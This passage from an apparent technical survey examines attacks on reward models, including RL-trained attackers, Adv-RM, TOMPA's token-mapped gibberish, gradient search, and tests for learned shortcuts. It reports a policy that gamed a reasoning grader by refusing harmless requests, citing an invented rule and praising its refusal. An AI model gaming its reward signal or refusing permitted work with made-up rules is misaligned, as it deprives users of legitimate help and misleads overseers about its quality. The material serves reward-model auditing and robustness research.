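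HotFlip and GCG compute how the reward changes with the text. Reinforcement learning computes how the attack model's probability of writing a text changes with the attack model's own weights θ. The average reward is Σ_y P_θ(y | x) · r(x, y), where P_θ(y | x) is the probability that the attack model writes y in reply to prompt x. Only P_θ depends on θ, and the gradient of any probability P equals P times the gradient of log P, so

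gradient of average reward = average of [r(x, y) · gradient of log P_θ(y | x)]

Both averages are over texts the attack model writes. The reward is only a multiplier in this formula, so there is no need to differentiate it.

In practice, the algorithm first subtracts a baseline from each score. Bukharin and colleagues use the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. Suppose the attack model writes four responses, which score −9, −9, −6 and 0. The multipliers are then −4, −4, 0 and +8. All four texts may score far below a good answer, but the update still makes the last one more likely, and the updated model writes the next batch.

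This signal is much cruder than a gradient through the reward model, because even a 2,048-token response yields only one number. Training can identify which tokens raised the score only by comparing many responses. If all the responses to a prompt get the same score, the attack model learns nothing from them.

The method can still work with few queries. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an attack model against language models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. The attack reduced these models' accuracy to 2% within 20 queries. Against language models that generate text, the trained attack model consistently did more damage than its untrained version.

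### Graders that reason before scoring

Search without gradients is useful when the grader's weights are hidden, and also when the grader is a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a mark. That reasoning is sampled token by token, and sampling has no useful gradient. Someone with the weights could hold the reasoning fixed and differentiate the final mark, but this would ignore how changing the answer changes the reasoning. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it uses only the mark.

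Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, showed that such graders can be fooled this way, although they had set out to train good policies. They trained graders with 4 and 8 billion parameters to imitate the reasoning and marks (0 to 9) of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then trained policies on the graders' marks without a KL penalty. Because whole-number marks often tie, they used the average mark weighted by the grader's probability for each one, which requires slightly more access to the grader than the mark alone.

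The scores that the larger model gave these policies rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. By then, a policy built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had learned to refuse harmless requests, cite an invented rule against them and praise its own refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its outputs and found this pattern in all of them. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, preferred this policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. Policies built on two Qwen models did not score as high on that benchmark.

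Attacking such a grader takes a lot of computation because it generates reasoning for every response. The 8-billion-parameter grader wrote nearly 1,000 tokens per verdict. Liu and colleagues ran the policy on 32 A100 GPUs and the grader on another 32. The 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or roughly 7,700 GPU-hours.

### Adv-RM: using a second reward model

A search that only raises the score may find good answers. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy on the target reward model's score for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. The policy produced successful attacks, by their standard criterion, on only 7.6% of test prompts. Many of its responses were good, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting.

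Their own method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model to steer the search towards bad text. Both models' scores are rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One could simply reward disagreement between the two, but they may disagree only about how good a good response is. Suppose that response A scores 6 on the target and 2 on the second model, while response B scores 1 and −2. A has the larger gap, 4 against 3, but only B is an answer that one of the models considers bad. Adv-RM therefore gives the second model extra weight:

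maximise the average of r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y), subject to r₁(x, y) > T(x)

Here r₁ is the target's score and r₂ is the second model's. The threshold T(x) is the target's average score for the starting model's responses to the same prompt. Bukharin and colleagues tried λ values of 8, 10 and 12. At λ = 10, the formula gives 6 − 20 = −14 for A and 1 + 20 = 21 for B.

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so the method turns the constraint into two cases:

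- If r₁ is above T(x), the attack model receives r₁ − λ · r₂.
- Otherwise it receives r₁ − C, where C is a constant meant to make this case always worse.

Below the threshold, the attack model can increase its reward only by raising the target's score. Above it, lowering the second model's score by one point increases the reward as much as raising the target's by ten. Adv-RM therefore searches for very bad text that the target still rates above average, and pushing the target's score much higher adds little reward.

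After training, a filter keeps only responses that pass the threshold and on which the two models disagree unusually strongly, meaning that the weighted difference r₁ − λ · r₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting model's responses.

Bukharin and colleagues removed these components one at a time in their synthetic setting:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 92.9% |
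| Without the filter | 73.3% |
| With equal weights for the two models | 16.4% |
| Without the threshold | 0% |

The last result makes sense given the size of λ. Without the threshold, the attack model can get a large reward for any text that the second model scores very low, even if the target scores it low too.

### What Adv-RM found

In the synthetic setting described earlier, a 70-billion-parameter model both labels the training data and judges the attacks. The second model in this setting differed from the 8-billion-parameter target only in the order of its training data. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts by both the standard and the strict criterion. TextFooler succeeded on 18.8% by the standard criterion, and StyleAdv, which rewrites answers in styles such as Shakespearean English, never succeeded.

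This setting favours Adv-RM because the second model was trained on the judge's labels, so a text it scores very low is likely to get a low score from the judge too. The correlation between the weighted difference and the judge's score was −0.70 on Adv-RM's texts but only −0.05 on ordinary responses, so the difference is a useful predictor of the judge's score only when the two models disagree strongly.

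The attacks on existing reward models are a better test, since people judged the texts. For the 27- and 340-billion-parameter targets, the second model was the 70-billion-parameter one; for that model, it was an in-house reward model. The table gives success rates, with the two comparison methods judged by people only:

| Target | Adv-RM, people | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Training on the target's score alone | TextFooler |
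|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% | 18% |

The paper summarises its success rates on the three models as over 80%, which slightly overstates the human figure for the largest.

Each model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave high scores to long responses with random text in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model overrated responses without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly, but attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron models. An attacker would therefore usually have to train a new attack model for each target.

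Adv-RM can't find a text that fools both reward models, because it heavily penalizes any text that the second model scores highly. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. It may matter most when the two models have similar training data and make the same errors.

In mathematics, a correctness label can replace the second model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets up a game in which a generator changes a correct reasoning step into a wrong one and tries to make the process reward model classify it as correct. A ground-truth label records whether the step is wrong, so an attack would still count as successful even if several reward models made the same error.

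### TOMPA: gibberish from a fluent model

Adv-RM's attack model starts as an ordinary chatbot, so it is very unlikely to write long strings of scrambled tokens, or to learn from them. Zhang and colleagues solved this problem with a fixed token mapping, in a method called TOMPA (Token Mapping Perturbation Attack):

1. The attack model writes a response, which is a list of token numbers.
2. A fixed table replaces each number with another.
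3. The reward model's tokeniser turns the new numbers into text.
4. The reward model scores this text as a reply to the original prompt.
5. GRPO makes the attack model's original tokens more likely if the resulting text scored above the average for its group.

Suppose the table turns "the" into "Concat" and "dog" into "Enumeration". When the attack model writes "the dog the dog", the reward model receives "Concat Enumeration Concat Enumeration". The attack model can thus explore gibberish while writing words to which it assigns high probability. Because the table never changes, the attack model can learn which of its own words lead to high scores. The training has no KL penalty, so the attack model's output doesn't have to stay fluent even before the table is applied.

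Because the reward model's tokeniser splits the text afresh before scoring, TOMPA also avoids the retokenisation problem described earlier.

Zhang and colleagues used two kinds of table. In "identity token mapping", the attack model and the reward model have different vocabularies, and the table keeps each token's number, so token 5,000 in Qwen's vocabulary becomes token 5,000 in Llama's, which is an unrelated piece of text. In "random permutation", the two models share a vocabulary, and the table is a random shuffle of it, made once before training, that leaves the special tokens in place.

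They trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots and tested on 100 others, with eight responses per prompt and at most 2,048 tokens per response. The targets were two 8-billion-parameter models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The Llama-based one ranked first on RewardBench 2. These are the results in the revised version of the paper, which differ from those first reported:

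| Text scored | Llama-based model, mean | Success rate | Qwen-based model, mean | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Identity token mapping | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Random permutation | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

As the low scores for random tokens show, these models reward only particular kinds of gibberish.

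On the Qwen-based model, 743 of the permutation attack's 800 responses outscored GPT-5's answers. At least one of the eight responses per prompt won on 94 of the 100 prompts. On those 94 prompts, 98.8% of responses won (743 of 752), so success depended almost entirely on the prompt, and trying eight times added little. Scores for the same prompt were also close together, with the lowest of the eight averaging +14.04 and the highest +15.49. This suggests that the attack model had learned a single method, which failed only when GPT-5's answer scored too high for it to match.

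The texts look different for each table. For a prompt requesting a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the permutation attack on the Llama-based model produced repeated strings such as "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with fragments in several languages. This text scored +43.75, while GPT-5's story scored +30.63. In the identity-mapping example, the name of one reserved control token repeats throughout. This may be a side effect of the table, which maps every Qwen number too large for Llama's list to its last entry.

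### The jump at the end of the text

Zhang and colleagues also cut the identity-mapping responses short at intervals of 256 tokens and scored each shortened version. On the Llama-based model, the shortest versions had negative average scores, and the averages for longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values. The average was about +7 at 1,792 tokens, well below GPT-5's +17.48, but above +30 at the full 2,048 tokens.

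The paper concludes that the extreme reward depends on sequence length. But cutting a response short also removes its ending, which may matter more. The reward model computes its score from the last position, and the attack model was rewarded only for complete responses, so its training did not encourage high scores for truncated ones. The last 256 tokens might get the extreme reward after a much shorter beginning, or even alone. Scoring them separately would show whether length or the ending causes the jump in reward. If the ending causes it, a limit on response length would offer little protection.

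### Trained attack models and gradient search compared

| | HotFlip and GCG | Adv-RM | TOMPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the target | Weights | Scores | Scores |
| Other models needed | None | An attack model and a second reward model | An attack model |
| Result of the search | One edited text | A model that writes attacks for new prompts | A model that writes attacks for new prompts |
| Readability | Usually nonsensical where edited | Often readable, with obvious faults | Gibberish |

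An attacker without access to weights can train an attack model or use the crude edits and masked-language-model swaps described earlier, since all of these need only the reward model's scores.

Gradient search and trained attack models differ in compute mainly because the search starts again for every text, while a trained model can be reused. Tamber and colleagues report that a full HotFlip evaluation of a 3-billion-parameter reward model, with 300 texts to attack, took about 24 hours on one H100 processor, or about five minutes per text. Adv-RM's attack model took about 12 hours to train on 16 A100s. Those 192 GPU-hours would be enough for about 2,400 HotFlip attacks at the same rate. This comparison is rough because the reward models differ and the H100 is faster than the A100. Even so, gradient search seems to need less compute for a few hundred texts, and a trained attack model less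 for many thousands.

The two approaches also find different texts. An attack model can change a whole response between one batch and the next, so it can get past the local optima that trap token-swapping searches, but it can only find texts that it has some chance of sampling. It also tends to produce similar texts. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that their attacks were not very diverse, because adding more than about 1,000 of them to a reward model's training data made the resulting policies worse. An auditor who wants to find many separate faults might do better to run gradient searches from many starting texts.

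No published experiment appears to compare a trained attack model with gradient search on the same reward model under the same budget. The closest is the beam-search comparison by Tamber and colleagues, which doesn't include a trained attack model. Chen and colleagues compared their trained attack model with a strong optimisation-based attack, and theirs did better in four of six settings, but they attacked text-generating language models rather than reward models.

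One reward model, the Llama-based Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, appears in both lines of work. HotFlip needed an average of 166 steps per answer on it, counting failures as 512 steps. At 256 variants per step, that is about 42,000 scores for one answer. A single pass over TOMPA's 10,000 training prompts takes 80,000 scores and trains a model that can attack any number of prompts, although generating the responses and updating the attack model take additional computation. The tasks also differed. HotFlip edited a rejected answer until it scored higher than the benchmark's chosen one, while TOMPA wrote gibberish from scratch that had to outscore GPT-5's answer.

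A fair test would give both methods the same prompts, answers to beat and number of GPU-hours, and let GCG start from 2,048 filler tokens. It would also show whether TOMPA's average of +43.78 is close to the highest score this model can give.

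## What the high-scoring texts show about learned shortcuts

The search on the smaller Skywork process reward model raised the scores of wrong solutions with words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". It is tempting to conclude that the model learned to treat these words as signs of good reasoning. That may be right, but a high score for bad text has at least three possible explanations, which can also act together:

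- **Learned shortcut.** A feature went with quality in the preference data, and training gave the feature a weight of its own.
- **Unconstrained score.** The text is so unlike the training responses that the loss never fixed its score, which happens to be high.
- **Inherited leaning.** The base language model already favoured the text, and preference training did not remove the preference.

The remedy depends on why a poor text scores highly. Better-balanced preference pairs should weaken a shortcut learned from the preference data, and a different base model may remove a bias inherited from the current one. If the training data simply didn't constrain the score for that kind of text, the high score may be harmless as long as no policy ever writes such a text.

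### How a feature gets its weight

A simplified reward model shows where the explanations part. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features, r = Σ w_k · f_k, where f_k is 1 if the response has feature k and 0 if it doesn't. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, each preference pair pushes the weight w_k by an amount proportional to

(1 − σ(gap)) · (f_k(y⁺) − f_k(y⁻))

where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. Take 1,000 pairs in which 600 chosen responses and 400 rejected ones contain bold type. At the start all gaps are zero, so the first factor is 0.5 and the pushes add up to 0.5 × (600 − 400) = 100. Bold type gains weight whether or not it makes an answer better. A string that occurs in no response gets a total push of zero and keeps its starting weight.

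Real networks have no separate weight for each feature, so training a reward model on fluent answers also changes the scores it gives gibberish. Those scores drift, and no training pair corrects them. The reward model's starting point comes largely from the base model, and the training pairs also leave biases inherited from it partly unconstrained. Unlike the drift, these biases can be predicted from the base model's probabilities.

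### Tests that separate the explanations

| Test | Learned shortcut | Unconstrained score | Inherited leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert the tokens into ordinary answers | Score rises | Little or erratic change | Score rises |
| Remove or reorder tokens | Score falls gradually, or only when the key feature goes | Score often collapses | Score falls gradually |
| Try other reward models | Works on models with similar training data | Rarely works | Works on models with the same base |
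| Count the tokens in training pairs | Commoner in chosen responses | Rare, or equally common in both | No particular pattern |

These are tendencies, and no single test is conclusive. For instance, trying the tokens on other prompts mainly rules out a fault tied to one prompt. TOMPA's gibberish scored higher than GPT-5's answers on nearly every prompt, but this would also happen if the reward model hardly used the prompt when the response was gibberish.

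Word counts should be per thousand tokens, because if chosen responses are 20% longer than rejected ones, nearly every word will occur more often in them. Even a real difference in frequency may come from something else that accompanies the word, so counting works best together with insertion.

### Trigger words that matched the training data

Wallace and colleagues ran most of these tests in 2019, on classifiers rather than reward models. One of their datasets was SNLI, in which a model classifies whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Among pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, adding "nobody" to the start of the second made one classifier label 99.43% as contradictions.

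To see whether the training data explained this, they ranked every word in those second sentences by its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

PMI is zero if the word and the label occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they occur together more often. If 90% of a word's occurrences are under a label that covers a third of the data, its PMI with that label is log 2.7, or about 1. Wallace and colleagues added 100 to each count so that rare words would not get extreme values.

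"Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word. All ten triggers listed for contradiction were above the 95th percentile for PMI, as were eight of ten for the neutral label and five of ten for entailment, the label for a second sentence that follows from the first. Attacks aimed at entailment were also the least successful, and most failed. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the classifiers associate entailment with words shared between the two sentences, which a fixed trigger can't supply.

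They then ran the test in reverse, choosing words from the counts without any search. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked", which all have high PMI with contradiction, cut one classifier's accuracy on entailment examples from about 89% to between 1% and 4%. This is strong evidence for a learned shortcut, because the words that worked could be predicted from the data alone.

The same approach explained much less on SQuAD, where a model answers a question by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues planted a false answer and searched for words to put around it. The trigger for "why" questions included "because", which has the highest PMI among words shortly before the true answers to those questions. It also included "why" and "how", which never occur there. For "where" questions, the trigger found by search succeeded 42.9% of the time. The planted answer succeeded 16.9% of the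 time alone, and 19.9% with the best of twenty random selections of high-PMI words around it.

Shuffling the words of the "why" trigger reduced its success rate from 31.6% to an average of 1.7%, but shuffling the "where" trigger reduced its rate only from 42.9% to 34.8%. Deleting any token weakened the triggers on the attacked model. On a different model, deleting some tokens raised the "why" trigger's success rate from 49.7% to 72.9%, so part of that trigger depended on peculiarities of the attacked model.

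Wallace and colleagues found a shortcut in a further test, in which they cut every question down to its question word. The triggers still succeeded 96% of the time for "why" and 100% for "who", "when" and "where". The model was choosing a phrase of the right type, such as a place for "where", largely regardless of the rest of the question. Counting single words would not have revealed this, so a reward-model string that fails the counting test may still exploit a more abstract learned shortcut.

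### The dispute over image classifiers

Image recognition researchers have long argued about whether adversarial examples exploit anything real in the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that they do. The paper defines a feature as any function f from images to numbers. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, and robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted small change to each image. A useful feature that isn't robust predicts the label on normal images, but a change too small for people to notice can reverse its prediction. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use such features along with ones people recognize, such as ears and tails.

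Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They changed each training image slightly so that a standard classifier would assign it to another class, and then relabelled it with that class. To a person, a picture of a dog now carried the label "cat". They trained a new classifier only on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on normal ones:

| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images |
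|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% |
| Altered, with the new class chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered, with the new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. In the last row, everything a person can see in the images points to the wrong class, so the new classifier must have learned from the small alterations, and what it learned also worked on real images. Ilyas and colleagues also found that attacks made for the original classifier more easily fooled the network designs that learned more from the altered images, as we would expect if attacks transfer because different networks learn the same fragile features.

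Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested another reason for the result with random classes, which is that the alterations may contain faint traces of the new class's ordinary, robust features. He attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy to these traces. Such traces don't explain the result with fixed classes, where the robust features mostly indicate the wrong class.

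Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that exploit nothing general. He searched for an altered image that a target classifier f would assign to the wrong class while ten other classifiers f_i still labelled it correctly, by minimising

loss(f, wrong class) + average loss(f_i, correct class)

Nakkiran's attacks fooled the target classifier 98.6% of the time and a newly trained classifier 0.8% of the time. The standard attack fooled the newly trained classifier 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with his images, a classifier trained on them reached 2.5% accuracy on normal images, compared with 23.7% for the standard attack in the same setting.

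Nakkiran also gave an example where the data contain no fragile features. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier could withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel, but a network changed its answer after a shift of 0.01 when it had been trained until it fitted even the wrong labels. Preference labels also contain errors and disagreements, so a reward model that fits them too closely might become similarly fragile.

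Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that every adversarial example exploits a useful feature, and that Nakkiran's results strengthened the link between transfer and such features. Both sides therefore accept that some adversarial examples exploit useful features and some do not. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) later found that these features are largely useless in self-supervised learning, where a network trains without labels, and called them shortcuts specific to one way of training.

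### How far the argument carries over to gibberish

A rejected response with a few swapped tokens still resembles the training data, so the swaps may exploit features that distinguish chosen from rejected responses. An experiment like the one in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" could test this. Researchers would edit rejected responses until they outscored the chosen ones, reverse the labels, train a new reward model on the reversed pairs and test it on normal pairs. Accuracy above 50% would mean that the edits contain features that predict preference. No such experiment on reward models appears to have been published.

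Gibberish written from scratch is a harder case because the argument of Ilyas and colleagues concerns features that vary among natural images and predict their labels. A feature absent from every response in the preference data can't predict anything in those data. A string like TOMPA's repeated "BrowserAnimationModule" might still activate some feature of good answers, such as neatly repeated structure, far more strongly than any real answer does. It might equally score highly by accident, and we can't tell which from its appearance.

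Nakkiran's result also affects how to interpret transfer tests, because the kind of weakness found depends on the search. Adv-RM rewards text that one reward model scores above average and a second scores very low. This objective closely resembles Nakkiran's and steers the search away from shortcuts that both models share. So although Adv-RM's attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron models, this is weak evidence that reward models share few shortcuts. A search that only raised one model's score would be a fairer test.

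### What edits to ordinary solutions show

Researchers can also look for shortcuts without any search, by changing one property of a normal answer and comparing the scores. Tiwari and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter Skywork and Qwen process reward models, on solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark of step-by-step mathematics. GPT-4o made eight kinds of edit and checked that each had worked as intended. These are the average changes in score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

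| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Add redundant words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Remove redundant words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Substitute an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

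The first four edits keep the reasoning intact and barely change the scores. Padding and trimming both lower the score slightly, whereas a model biased towards length should reward padding and penalise trimming. The last four edits should lower the score of a sound solution. The clearest fault is that Skywork's score changes little when a false assumption is inserted, although this may be partly justified. In the paper's example, the inserted sentence assumes that two numbers are both greater than 20, and the rest of the solution may not depend on that assumption.

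The comparison between the two models is less reliable because the paper gives average falls without starting scores, and a solution that starts at 0.3 can't lose 0.78. The paper also describes Skywork as reliably penalising the mismatch in the unrelated questions and Qwen as largely missing it, yet Qwen's average fall is larger. One caption likewise describes Qwen as missing the false assumptions, although these lowered its scores by 0.78 on average.

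Tiwari and colleagues conclude that process reward models may detect fluency instead of verifying logic. The small effect of rephrasing doesn't test this, because a rephrased solution is as fluent as the original. A better test would make the text clumsy without changing the mathematics, for example by deleting every connective. The models' trouble with false assumptions shows that they check logic weakly, which is consistent with a preference for fluency but doesn't establish one.

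These results also don't confirm or refute the claim about "Therefore" and "Thus", because the search found those words on the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model and the researchers tried the edits only on the larger ones. To show that the connectives cause the high scores, the researchers would have to add them alone to ordinary wrong solutions, remove them from the optimised sequence, and count them in the training data.

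### reWordBench and the boxed answer

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to reward models that score whole responses. They made 28 kinds of edit to the prompts and responses of RewardBench and measured how often each model still preferred the better response. Most edits change both responses in the same way, so any loss of style should affect both equally. Some add quotation marks, typing errors or a meaningless phrase such as "and true is true". One of the more adversarial edits adds the comment "# bad" after every line of the better program and "# good" after every line of the worse one.

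All ten models lost accuracy, in many cases falling below the 50% expected from guessing. The drops were similar for the seven models that output a score directly and the three that compare responses by generating text, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Of the seven scoring models, the one that was most accurate on the original benchmark lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits. Wu and colleagues designed the edits by hand without targeting any model, and they expect a targeted search to reduce accuracy further.

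One edit comes close to the standard set by Wallace and colleagues. In every mathematics item of RewardBench, the better response marks its final answer with the typesetting command for a box, and the worse response puts it under the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%.

If the format alone decides a share p of the pairs and the content decides the rest, the swap reverses the verdict on exactly that share, so p is roughly 0.95 − 0.73, or 22%. A model that relied only on the format would have fallen from 100% to 0%, so this one also used the content.

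Wu and colleagues found the regularity in the benchmark and only hypothesize that the models learned it. They did not count how often it appears in the training data. A reward model might have learned it from preference pairs with a similar pattern, or its base model might already associate boxed answers with correct mathematics. Testing the format swap on reward models with different base models but the same training data would help to separate these explanations.

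Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. Where s is the annotated score of a response y and y′ is its paraphrase, they minimised

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

With α = 10, the average loss of accuracy under the edits fell from 15.3 to 7.9 percentage points on ordinary conversations and from 20.7 to 15.8 on code and mathematics. Accuracy on the original conversations fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. The training used only paraphrases, yet it also helped against the other edits. This suggests that many of the failures come from a general sensitivity to wording, though there could still be separate shortcuts, since paraphrasing changes many surface features at once and may weaken several shortcuts. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used the same edits to compare training methods for reward models built on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5.

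### Length and formatting

Length is the best-known candidate for a shortcut in reward models. Wu and colleagues give it as their example of a misleading regularity, citing earlier work in which annotators more often preferred the longer response. Length therefore predicts preference, at least in some datasets. But annotators may prefer a longer answer because it is more complete, so a better test is to pad an answer with empty words and see whether its score rises. Padding did not raise scores from the two process reward models, though this is only weak evidence about reward models for general conversation.

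Length doesn't explain TOMPA's results either, because random strings of the same length scored far below GPT-5's answers.

A search on the small Gemma-based reward model that Christian and colleagues studied gives some direct evidence that formatting can raise scores. Adding asterisks for bold type to "LOVE" raised its score by 4.5 points. This could be a learned shortcut if annotators often preferred answers with bold type.

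A leaning inherited from the base model would explain it just as well. Christian and colleagues ranked tokens by how much Llama favours them over Gemma, and the pair of asterisks came last, so Gemma was already much more inclined than Llama to begin a reply with bold type. The same developer trained a Llama-based reward model on the same preference pairs, which allows a simple test. If the asterisks raise the score of "LOVE" as much in that model, the preference data are the likelier cause, and if they raise it only a little, the base model is.

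### Looking inside the reward model

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 look for the features responsible for high scores in the reward model's internal activations. They use sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a much larger dictionary. Training minimizes both the error in reconstructing the original vector and a penalty on the total activation of the features, which keeps most of them at zero. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

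*SAFER* (2025) in effect applies the counting test to these features. It runs chosen and rejected responses from safety data through a reward model and selects the features whose activations differ most between the two. GPT-4o then rates each feature's relevance to safety, and SAFER keeps only those with the top rating. The same procedure could be adapted to find shortcuts by keeping features whose activations differ strongly but which are unrelated to quality. This might detect abstract patterns that word counts miss, like the one in SQuAD.

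*SteerRM* (2026) generates pairs of responses that differ only in format or style, identifies the reward model's features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them while the model computes a score, without retraining it. If a preference for bold type disappears when the corresponding feature is suppressed, the preference depended on that feature. This would not show whether the feature got its influence from the preference data or from the base model.

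Two other studies use sparse autoencoders more broadly. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so each score can be traced to a small number of features. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) attributes unstable preferences to over-reliance on unstable features, and finds a pattern in the activations that separates unstable cases from stable ones. A feature can be unstable without being a shortcut, so this finding is less direct evidence of what causes a high score.

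An auditor could pass the strings found by GCG or TOMPA through such an autoencoder and see which features they activate. If the same features also distinguish chosen from rejected responses, the reward model has probably learned a shortcut. This test requires the autoencoder to reconstruct gibberish accurately, and one trained on ordinary text may not.

### Which claims pass the tests

| Claim | Evidence so far | Main gap |
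|---|---|---|
| Llama-based models favour words for agency, Gemma-based ones words for communion (Christian and colleagues) | Many prompts, ten models, base-model probabilities and controlled training | Effect on full-length answers |
| Reward models favour boxed answers (Wu and colleagues) | Format swap, and a regularity counted in the benchmark | Count in the training data |
| Bold type raises the score of a one-word answer (Christian and colleagues) | The same word with and without asterisks | Other models, and a count |
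| Connectives raise the score of wrong solutions (Tiwari and colleagues) | The whole sequence works on eight new solutions | Connectives tested alone, and a count |
| Models overrate repeated prompts or missing punctuation (Bukharin and colleagues) | Patterns in texts that people judged to be bad | The same edits to ordinary answers, and a count |
| Repeated code strings score highly (Zhang and colleagues) | Random tokens score low | Insertion, reordering, other models and a count |

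Only the first claim has a well-tested cause, which is the base model. The boxed answer is the best-supported candidate for a learned shortcut. The evidence on bold type shows what raises the score but not why. The last three claims rest mainly on reading the strings. Reading them can suggest a shortcut but can't distinguish it from an accident of the search.

It would be easy to check whether missing punctuation raises the score by itself or only in the texts that Adv-RM found. Researchers could strip the punctuation from a few hundred ordinary answers and score them again with the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model.

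Christian and colleagues' findings on word frequency and the names of groups describe tendencies across many tokens and several models, so they don't depend on one odd string. But they too lack a count of these patterns in the preference data.

"ERCHANTABILITY" would be a good first case for a full set of tests. It became the top-scoring token of a Qwen-based model only during preference training, so the base model's initial bias can't fully explain its score. The researchers trained that model, so they can check the preference pairs for the fragment. If it is more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones, it may be a learned shortcut. If it never occurs in the pairs, its score probably rose as a side effect of what the model learned about other text.

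## Whether reinforcement learning finds the same weaknesses

Reinforcement learning starts from a fluent language model, so the policy may never write the gibberish that a gradient search finds. Zhang and colleagues note that the reward hacking reported so far mostly exploits superficial features of meaningful text. If policies only write meaningful text, a reward model could be easy to fool with gibberish and still be safe to train against.

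This objection combines two claims. One is that the KL penalty outweighs the extra reward from gibberish, even for a policy that has already found it. The other is that a policy almost never samples gibberish, so it can't learn to repeat it. A developer can change the penalty with one setting, but gibberish is rare because of the starting model.

### What the KL penalty rules out

As noted earlier, the best possible policy under the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to the starting model's probability times e^(r/β). Comparing a bad response b with a good one g gives

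policy(b) / policy(g) = [start(b) / start(g)] · e^((r(b) − r(g)) / β)

The bad response is therefore more likely than the good one when

r(b) − r(g) > β · [log start(g) − log start(b)]

As an illustration, suppose that each token of gibberish is 100,000 times less likely under the starting model than a token of a good answer. The gap in log probability is then 11.5 per token. Tamber and colleagues used β values of 0.01 and 0.02 in their own training runs, which give these thresholds:

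| Length in tokens | Total gap | Advantage needed, β = 0.01 | Advantage needed, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 230 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 2,303 | 23 | 46 |
| 2,048 | 23,578 | 236 | 472 |

These numbers depend on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Tamber and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a standard deviation of 1 for the starting model's responses, so 2.3 would mean 2.3 standard deviations. A short string could plausibly reach that. TOMPA's stronger attack beat GPT-5's answers by 26 points on the Llama-based model, but even that would be far too little for 2,048 tokens.

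However, TOMPA's texts may incur a smaller penalty than the table suggests, because they are repetitive. Once a string has appeared several times, a language model no longer assigns further copies a low probability. At β = 0.01, an advantage of 26 points would outweigh the penalty if the average gap were below about 1.3 per token.

It is also easier for a string to beat one good answer than to dominate the policy's output, because most prompts have a vast number of good answers. A policy that always wrote the same string would incur a penalty of β times the string's full negative log probability. For the string to dominate, its reward minus that penalty would have to exceed the best result available from ordinary text.

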